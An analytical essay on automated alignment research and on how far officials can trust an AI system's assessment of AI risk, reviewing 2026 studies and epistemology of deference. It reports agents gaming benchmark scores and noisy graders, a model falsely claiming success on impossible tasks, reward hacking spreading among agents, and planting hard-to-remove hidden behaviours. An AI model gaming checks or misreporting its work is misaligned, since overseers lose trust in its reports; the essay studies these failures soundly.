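### Ten known failures

In a second, broader study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten ways models misbehave, including sycophancy, deception, revealing private information and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again.

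The score combined three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, for each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root, so an agent couldn't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero.

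According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and, in nearly all cases, in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. These methods carried over to new cases much better than those in the April study.

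For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to come up with a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human ideas. That average includes three failures where no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours.

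Chen and colleagues don't treat this apparent win for the agents as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea and never got to improve it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could change course. First ideas rarely work in machine learning, so the researchers were at a large disadvantage.

The agents' score is also biased upward because it is the best of about 150. If every method would close 50% of the gap on average, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the 150 scores would typically be about 58%, and the extra 8 points would be luck. The results on unseen benchmarks are some protection against this, since a method that was only lucky on one set of tests would probably not do well on another.

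In its summary, Anthropic compares the 85% of the deception gap that the agents closed with 20% for people, but the human figure is an average over several researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also gave some teams of agents a human idea to start from, but these teams did no better than those that chose their own direction. So the agents may not need much guidance on how to fix a known failure. But people had already provided a lot of guidance by deciding which failures to study and by building and checking the benchmarks.

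The fixes may have harmed the models in ways that the study was too small to measure properly. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but on their tests a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as clear, so the check could miss a noticeable decline. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

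Some agents also gamed the scoring. A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these became a reported result. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure covers only cheating that the monitor could detect.

Chen and colleagues originally titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more modest, dropping "reliably" and adding "well-characterized". In the original introduction, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They now contrast benchmarks specified in advance with open-ended human judgement. The new wording is more accurate, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

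In a smaller experiment, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, which is the part of the study closest to what the companies eventually want. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and gave the Opus model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

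This is impressive, but the score covers the same ten failures, and Chen and colleagues say it doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. A model could get full marks on the benchmarks for all ten failures and still have an eleventh that nobody had thought to look for.

### Research without a score

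Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a numerical score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for model usage. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

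The agents did all of the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers pointed out design flaws, the agents mostly added caveats and continued. Both agents also gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budgets.

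Two papers are a very small sample, and graders might be harsh on a paper when they know an AI wrote it and have their own favourite approach to its question. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, Kirgis and colleagues saw almost all the same faults when they gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different set-up, so the software around the model was probably not the only cause.

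*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) suggests one reason why research is harder. It tested models on software and research tasks after removing some requirements from the instructions, so that the models had to infer them. The eight leading models kept 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. An agent that overlooks a software requirement can often see the program fail, whereas an experiment that lacks a control group still runs and produces a result that doesn't mean much.

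AI systems can sometimes do well without a useful score to aim for. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that does alignment research, in which teams of Claude agents worked for hours with little supervision. In one project, the agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so firmly that later training wouldn't remove it. The scoring was far too easy, and the agents got top marks almost at once. They then made up harder tests, used those to improve their methods and succeeded. The researchers considered this the best of the three projects, and when they ran it again, much the same thing happened.

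The most open-ended project went worst. The agents had to collect evidence and write a post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and another model graded the post. The post hardly changed over about 150 submissions, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and spent most of their effort trying to get a lucky one. The researchers had fixed the conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged this.

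Writing that post was the closest the agents came in these studies to judging AI risk, because they had to gather different kinds of evidence and draw an overall conclusion. One badly graded project can't establish that AI systems are incapable of this, though it does show that a rising score means little when the grader is poor.

### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute make the fullest case against relying on automated alignment research to judge overall risk. They think that research agents could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone and careful people check their work.

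In one hypothetical plan, each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe to use. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to be calibrated. If researchers give each of 100 systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming.

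Such an assessment involves hard-to-check tasks, which are research tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise two. The first is deciding what measurements show about the thing researchers care about, for example whether a model that passes an honesty test would also be honest when it could gain from lying. The second is combining many pieces of evidence that aren't independent. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe, but if all ten assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, an error in that theory could undermine them all. The overall assessment can therefore be badly wrong even if every paper is careful and correct about its own uncertainty.

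People make mistakes like these too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether. They could correct this because further experiments contradicted it, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe, the first clear evidence against that conclusion might be a catastrophe.

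Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI systems' errors will be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the systems learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice. Suppose a body of research contains 100 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but 10% of the subtle ones. They find 97 errors and miss 23. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the reviewers find about 12 errors and miss about 18. The research looks about eight times cleaner, but the number of missed errors has fallen by only a fifth.

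Other differences could make this worse. An AI agent may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. AI systems can also produce far more research than people have time to read. Eventually, they may make some arguments that no human can follow, and reviewers couldn't find the errors in those.

It is hard to know how large this problem currently is, because nobody can directly count the errors that every reviewer missed. Most of the evidence comes from errors that somebody noticed. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, which is a good reason not to trust a model's account of its work without checking it.

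Some readers think Bowkis and colleagues worry about the wrong problem. In a reply to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper, one of them argues that people will give AI-generated research less weight because they will know it contains errors, even if they don't know where. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. Weak evidence that leaves everyone close to what they already believed would be a bigger problem than false confidence.

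I expect this is true of cautious readers in general, but they have to know roughly how unreliable the research is to discount it by the right amount. A company that has spent heavily on a new model also has an incentive to discount good news too little. Another reply is a comparison with the models that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of mortgages. The mathematics was correct, but the banks had estimated how often loans would fail together from years in which house prices had only gone up. Checking the calculations again wouldn't have helped, because somebody had to question the assumption behind them.

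Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train AI systems to do hard-to-check tasks well. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can check, such as predicting how an experiment will turn out, and hope that the skill carries over. But they could tell whether it had carried over only if someone could check the harder tasks. Alternatively, people could use AI to help them check the harder tasks, by breaking a question into smaller ones or having two AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller questions would still call for judgement, though, and existing methods provide no way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected.

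### The more hopeful case

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already considered this problem in 2025, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and was more optimistic. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some research, all that matters is whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, which includes biology and physics, people also have to judge whether an experiment was good and what it means, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments or check them mathematically. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

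Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can test its ideas, regardless of how much deep thought went into them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that others could check.

Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science that is unusually convenient to do. Alignment researchers can inspect the inside of a model at will and repeat an experiment on the identical model a thousand times, which neuroscientists can't do with a living brain. People have a good record of telling good biology from bad, so he expects they could also evaluate this kind of work from AI systems. To begin with, people only need AI researchers as good as the best human ones, which should be easier to achieve and to check than a safe superintelligence.

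He is much less hopeful about conceptual alignment research, which includes working out what could go wrong and planning for it. He also accepts that arguing that a system is safe is partly conceptual work, since someone has to combine the different kinds of evidence. So he largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the difficulty is. They differ mainly in how much they think the easier research can help with the harder research.

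Carlsmith thinks AI-run alignment research can help a great deal with judging AI risk. Thousands of automated researchers could run experiments on ways of checking AI work. One experiment would give non-experts a question that experts can already answer, let them listen to two AI systems debating it, and measure whether they get closer to the experts' answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test. The automated researchers could also study what goes on inside models, which would help people judge whether a model is honestly trying to do good research. This would be useful because people evaluate a source as well as its work. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still find out who wrote it and how.

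This seems to be the best plan anyone has. If debates help non-experts agree with experts, that is some evidence that debates would help experts with questions nobody can answer yet, but it isn't proof, because the hardest questions may be hard for different reasons. Carlsmith himself notes that researchers can usually retry a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but they might not get a second try if there is a serious flaw in the case for a model's safety.

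The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Carlsmith's ordering. The agents did best when they had a score to raise, and worst on the post that another model graded. But Kirgis and colleagues' questions were ordinary experimental science, and the agents failed at those too. If newer models still fail at them, the large supply of automated experimental research that Carlsmith's plan depends on doesn't exist yet.

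Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments when researchers already have some idea of what they are aiming for. Conceptual research means working out what they should aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system better behaved, for instance by going through its training data or watching it during training, and is closer to engineering than to science.

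Under this scheme, the April study was empirical research, and Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was mostly direct work. People did the conceptual work of choosing the ten failures and their benchmarks. Researchers usually count benchmark design as part of experimental work, and Cotton-Barratt agrees that it is often the hardest part. But he groups it with conceptual research because both lack a reliable signal of progress, which makes them hard to automate.

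Cotton-Barratt expects AI companies to automate experimental alignment research without special effort, since it takes much the same skills as making AI more capable, which they are automating anyway. If so, people who can say what the experiments should measure will become more valuable. frmsaul (2026) makes a similar point in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* and adds that some questions are hard to turn into a score. One is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is close to what a company most needs to know.

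### Which alignment questions could they be experts on?

A system could meet Croce's capacity condition for some alignment questions and not for others:

| Question | What would settle it | What the 2026 studies show |
|---|---|---|
| Can a strong model recover most of this performance gap? | Running the method on new data | Yes on the original task, with mixed results on others |
| Can training make this model less sycophantic? | Several benchmarks, including unseen ones | Agents beat researchers' first ideas |
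| Does this model ever deceive people under pressure? | One clear example, if the answer is yes | AI auditors already search for such examples |
| Do these benchmarks measure what matters? | Partly, how the model behaves later | People made most of these choices |
| How likely is the next model to scheme? | Possibly nothing, until it is too late | Neither Anthropic study tested this |

AI systems have a good claim to expertise on the sycophancy question and others like it. Given a model, a known failure and decent benchmarks, they can find a training method that works, and they have done so for ten failures. They rely partly on trial and error, but so do human experts. Their claim is weaker on weak-to-strong supervision, because we don't yet know how much of what they found holds beyond a few datasets.

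Besides having a score, these questions can each be answered with one good example that shows a method works or a model has a certain fault, and other people can rerun it. AI systems are well suited to finding such examples because they can search through a great many possibilities, but no example can show that a model is safe.

A search that finds no fault is evidence that there isn't one, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden fault, and an AI system looks for one and finds nothing. If the system detects 90% of such faults, the chance that the model has one falls to about 1%. If it detects only 20%, the chance is still about 8%. Researchers can estimate the system's detection rate by planting faults for it to find, but a fault that arises by itself in a more capable model may be better hidden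 than any they planted.

AI systems could therefore become experts at showing that particular models are dangerous well before anyone has reason to call them experts at showing that models are safe. They might already be good at estimating overall risk, but we have no record of such estimates to check. Success at fixing known failures is only weak evidence of this ability, because the hard part of judging overall risk is deciding what the known failures leave out. Human alignment researchers don't have much of a record either, so by the research-based standard it is unclear whether the field has any experts on overall risk.

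## How much weight should an AI research assistant's view of AI risk get?

Suppose an official who studied computer science but has never worked on alignment has to decide whether a company may release a new AI model. She gives the company's 400-page safety report to an AI research system, which rates the risk of a serious accident as low. Nobody has recorded how often such assessments are right, so she has no track record to tell her how far to trust this one. But the system has read the whole report and probably knows more about alignment research than she does, so it would be odd to ignore its assessment.

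### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what the official should do with her own reasons, such as the fact that two of the company's safety engineers resigned last month and won't tell her why. On the pre-emption view, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, an authority's word replaces one's own reasons. If the system is an authority on AI risk, the official should believe its verdict and set the resignations aside. On the total evidence view, the verdict is one more reason, perhaps a very strong one, and she should weigh it together with the resignations.

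The main argument for pre-emption is based on track records. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 90% of the time and the official 70%, and that their mistakes are independent. Out of every 100 questions they will disagree on about 34, and the system will be right on 27 of those. If she always follows the system, she gets 90 answers right. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, she gets only about 80. Following her own view even some of the time makes her less accurate, so it seems she should drop her own reasons entirely.

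Defenders of the total evidence view can reply that she has weighed the evidence badly. When she and the system disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 in the system's favour, so she should side with it every time, as pre-emption requires, but with about 79% confidence instead of 90%. When they agree, she should be about 95% confident. Weighing her own view correctly makes her no less accurate and gives her a better idea of when the system is more likely to be wrong.

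The best case for pre-emption is that people give their own reasons too much weight and may also count them twice. If the system has already allowed for the fact that the company ran its tests only in English, and the official then marks its verdict down for the same reason, she counts that weakness twice. Someone who knows she tends to do this might do better by simply following the authority. But to justify that, she needs evidence that the authority is more accurate than she is on questions of this kind, and there isn't any yet for overall AI risk.

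Lange thinks that the usual objections to pre-emption are more serious for AI than for human authorities. An authority may not have considered everything a layperson knows, but an AI system's excellent statistics can lead people to assume that it has. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority. They may notice hesitation, inconsistency or obvious prejudice in a human, but Lange thinks AI systems lack such warning signs. AI systems may also shape what else their users read. Finally, a doctor who abandons her own reasoning for a program's unexplained diagnosis is left without any reasoning.

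The complaints about warning signs and missing reasons apply more to a program that reads scans than to current language models. Some of these models often decline to answer, and all of them can write pages of reasons. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reasons are good and on how people respond to them.

In place of pre-emption, Lange proposes that people treat an AI authority's output as a contributory reason. They should normally defer to it, but withhold or reconsider their deference if

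- the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- they have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The official's case meets at least two of these conditions. Nobody has validated the system on overall risk, and it had no information about the resignations. She could add that information and ask for a new assessment, as Lange suggests for cases like this.

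These conditions are useful, but they are all-or-nothing, while the idea of a contributory reason suggests that the verdict's weight can vary by degree. If a condition applies, the official still has to decide how much weight to give the verdict, and she should probably give it some. Lange also accepts that few current AI systems would qualify as authorities under this account.

Löschke (2025) argues in *Credible LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, that AI advice seems to require the total evidence view, whether or not human expert advice does, because only that view secures meaningful human control. But the official could believe everything the system told her and still keep the final decision, so wanting control over decisions doesn't determine what she should believe. Lange instead argues from belief to control, holding that people have to stay involved because someone must notice when one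 of the four conditions applies.

Specialists who defer to an AI system still need the skills to notice its mistakes. Lange worries that those who always defer will lose this ability, and *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) warns of similar "deskilling". This is a problem for pre-emption even where it works well, because specialists who follow a reliable system for ten years may well become unable to tell when it stops being reliable.

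### Arguments and displayed reasoning

On the total evidence view, the official should weigh the system's verdict, but the view doesn't specify how heavily. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. Each can also help someone decide how much weight a single source deserves.

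A layperson can seldom judge an expert's argument directly, because many of its premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But she can judge how a debate between experts goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other has none, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman adds, more cautiously, that quick and smooth answers may also be a sign, though a good debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

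A language model's speed and fluency aren't evidence of expertise, because it answers nearly everything quickly and fluently. Its ability to answer every objection is only weak evidence. An official can see this by asking one session to argue that the risk is low and another to argue that it's high. If both argue well, she has learned only that the system is good at arguing.

AI systems have one advantage here. They can break much of an argument that only specialists can assess into claims that a non-specialist can check. An official can ask a model 200 questions, far more than a busy professor would answer, and look up some of the answers herself. For example, she can check the claim "The company never ran the deception tests with internet access switched on" in the test report.

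Reading the reasons may also make her too trusting. Many models display a "chain of thought", text that they generate on the way to an answer and that resembles someone thinking aloud. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that such text makes a system look like a thinker, and that people who also believe the system is cleverer than they are will then defer to it. Theirs is a position paper without an experiment of its own, and they say that displayed reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference. But they cite several relevant findings:

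- Attaching a supposed explanation to an answer can raise people's trust in it even if the content of the explanation is random.
- When a medical system's explanation contradicted known facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".
- Specific explanations seem to make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations.
- In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople rely too much on the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

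Most of this research is about explanations of medical advice, so it is indirect evidence about displayed reasoning on AI risk. The skin study is the most worrying for the official, because on AI risk she is more like the study's laypeople than its doctors.

Asking a model for its reasons is useful if the official is going to check them, although Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking. Each reason is a place where she might find that the verdict fails. With a bare verdict of "low risk", she would have nothing to look up. The danger is that she will treat the existence of the list as evidence. One precaution is to count a reason only after checking it, and to give unchecked reasons no more weight than the bare verdict would have had.

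### Ten copies that agree

If one system says the risk is low, the official might ask nine more. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, to work out when extra agreement should count. Let H be the claim that the risk is low. Learning that a source X believes H multiplies the odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

Learning that Y agrees with X multiplies the odds again, by

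P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

If Y believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Y's agreement is evidence for X's view only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong.

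Suppose the official starts with even odds that the risk is low, and ten copies of a model all rate it as low. Each copy is right 80% of the time, whether the risk is low or high. If their mistakes are independent, each rating multiplies the odds that the risk is low by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ten ratings multiply them by 4^10, or about a million, so she could be practically certain that the risk is low.

But copies of one model have the same training, so they may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all ten share a single verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that they judge independently. The probability that all ten say "low" is then

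- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.454 if the risk is low;
- 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.100 if it is high.

The odds are about 4.5 to one, or 82%. A single copy would have given her 80%, so the other nine added two percentage points.

Lowering the chance of a shared verdict from 50% to 1% raises the odds only to about 57 to one. Odds of a million to one require near certainty that the copies are independent, and their unanimity is a reason to doubt that. Ten independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all reach the right answer only about 11% of the time. If the official began by thinking a shared verdict was as likely as not, hearing ten identical answers should make her about 90% sure that the copies share one.

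Human experts aren't fully independent either, because they read the same papers and often learned from the same people. Goldman thinks an expert's agreement still counts if she reached her view by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or if she checked a colleague's reasoning for flaws the colleague had missed. The official can do something similar by using models from different developers and asking one to look for reasons another's verdict might be wrong. This helps only up to a point, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Bowkis and colleagues' worry about papers that all depend on one mistaken theory also applies to models.

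Agents that can read one another's work are even less independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. The agents were told not to cheat on programming problems, but one of the tests was faulty and only code that cheated could pass it. When agents could see in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, with 34% of the agents who saw those cheats in the record also cheating.

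Vaid studied behavior, not opinions about risk. All the tasks were programming tasks, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied it. The results therefore don't show that a mistaken view of AI risk would spread through a team of agents in the same way, but they do show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on what it has seen other agents do. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so agents' reports may have a common source even when they are written in different styles.

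When agents that had cheated stayed in the same conversation for a new problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents given only a predecessor's notes cheated 39% of the time. Someone who wants independent opinions should therefore start separate sessions and collect every answer before any agent sees another's.

### Credentials and interests

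Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate confirms that the candidate has mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are benchmark scores and evaluations by outside institutes, but none of these shows that a system is good at estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

Proving VP ≠ VNP would show that a system is very clever, but it would not by itself show that the system's opinion on AI risk deserves respect. When people see strong performance on a narrow task and assume broad competence, they commit what Lack and colleagues call a fallacy of composition. Their example is a program that is good at finding pneumonia on chest scans and that people then trust with rarer diseases. The inference is a little safer for humans, because the abilities behind one intellectual skill often help with others,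 though many great scientists have had foolish opinions about politics.

Goldman suggests that laypeople can reasonably trust people trained by experts who have proved themselves. Language models have, in a sense, trained on everything alignment researchers have published. But those researchers haven't proved themselves at judging overall risk, so the models have no established expertise to inherit.

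Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI model has no financial stake in its developer, but the developer trained it and would like officials to think its products are safe. Staff could bias the model without being told to, by giving lower ratings to gloomy answers they find unreasonable.

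A model could also be biased toward overestimating the danger if it has learned from the literature on AI catastrophes, because people who worry about them have written far more on the subject than people who don't. Goldman mentions that whole research communities can exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding, and human specialists on AI risk, inside and outside AI companies, have careers that depend on the subject.

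The official can test for some of this. She could give the system the same safety report three times, once with its own developer's name on it, once with a competitor's and once with no name. If it puts the risk at 2% for its own developer and 5% for the competitor, the name has changed the estimate, because the evidence was identical. She could also ask one session why the model is safe enough to release and another why it is too dangerous. If the estimate shifts to match the question, it reflects the wording rather than the evidence. A system could pass both tests and still be biased about AI in general, since that bias would affect every version equally.

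### Forecasting records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a layperson's best evidence for judging experts. Laypeople can sometimes assess these records themselves, because a claim that only experts can evaluate now may become one that anyone can check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can assess that prediction today, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up.

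AI systems now have good records on short-term predictions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares them with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a different test. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting world events.) On some of that test's questions, the forecasters can see a market price,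 so part of the skill may be knowing when to copy it.

These are good reasons to take an AI system seriously about what will happen next quarter, but they give us little reason to trust its view of catastrophes. The forecasting questions are typically about events within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver, and everyone soon learns the answer. The forecasters can also draw on many similar cases, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale people worry about.

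Waiting for a longer record doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. After five years without one, the evidence favours the lower estimate by 0.99^5 to 0.9^5, or about 1.6 to one, which is hardly enough to choose between them. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be no survivors to assess the forecasts.

Human experts are not clearly a safer source, because their record on AI is not very good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by people. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about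 2054. Less than two years later, work with Claude models led to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Company leaders did best in Todd's review and were only slightly too optimistic. This result counts against dismissing them because of their financial interests. Such interests are a reason to discount what someone says, but that person may also have seen the unreleased models.

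Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario of very rapid progress and estimated that the measurable parts were advancing at about 65% of the speed they had predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

None of these forecasts tests judgement about catastrophe either. They were about what AI would be able to do and how much money it would make, and someone could be right about both but wrong about whether it will harm anybody. Forecasters mostly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right about that even though they underestimated the technology. Todd's review also scored people, not AI systems, but it may still be relevant to AI systems because a model that learned about AI from what people wrote in 2024 could have absorbed the same underestimates.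 Since the human forecasters underestimated AI, the official can't treat the human consensus as the correct answer and mark the system against it.

### What to accept, what to check and what to decide oneself

The official should write down her own estimate and her reasons for it before she reads the system's verdict. Otherwise she won't know afterwards how much the verdict has changed her view, or whether she has forgotten about the resignations. She can then sort the system's claims by how she would find out if each one were wrong.

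She can accept the system's results when they have been confirmed independently. If the system reports a prompt that makes the new model explain how to attack a water supply, and the company's engineers get the same result, her opinion of the system hardly matters. The same goes for a calculation she has run in a separate program. She can also accept its many small claims about the safety report's contents if a sample holds up. If she checks 20 at random and all are correct, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the full set are wrong.

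She should check anything that the verdict of low risk depends on and that nobody has confirmed. Some of the checks need no knowledge of alignment:

1. Ask the same question in several new sessions, with wording that leans each way, because an unstable answer deserves little weight.
2. Ask models from other developers before any of them has seen another's answer, and treat copies of one model as roughly one opinion.
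3. Change the company's name in the report.
4. Tell the system about the resignations. In a separate session, tell it something irrelevant in the same worried tone. If both change its estimate equally, it is reacting to the tone.
5. Ask for predictions with dates, such as how often the new model will fail an outside audit next month. Marchal and colleagues want trustworthy AI agents to be open to being proved wrong, and this is a cheap way to achieve some of that.

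Other checks require expertise. An official can't easily tell whether a benchmark measures honesty or only the appearance of it, so she should ask a human specialist about the two or three most important assumptions instead of asking for another overall verdict.

A researcher assessing whether a model is dangerous should make her own estimate of the probability, using the AI system's rating as one input. Suppose she starts at 10%. She expects the system to rate about 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones "low risk", since it can easily miss a well-hidden fault. A "low risk" rating should then lower her estimate only to about 7%, while a "high risk" rating should raise it to about 31%. When a system seldom raises false alarms but often misses real dangers, its "high risk" ratings deserve much more weight than its "low risk" ones.

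Her figures of 90% and 60% are guesses. If the system actually rates 80% of dangerous models as low-risk, a low-risk rating should lower her estimate of the risk only to 9%.

She also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The system can tell her what regulators accept for aircraft or nuclear power, and it may point out a consequence she had missed. But whether a 7% chance of a serious accident is too high depends on what the public would gain from the model and who would be hurt, and she is the one who has to justify her decision to the public.
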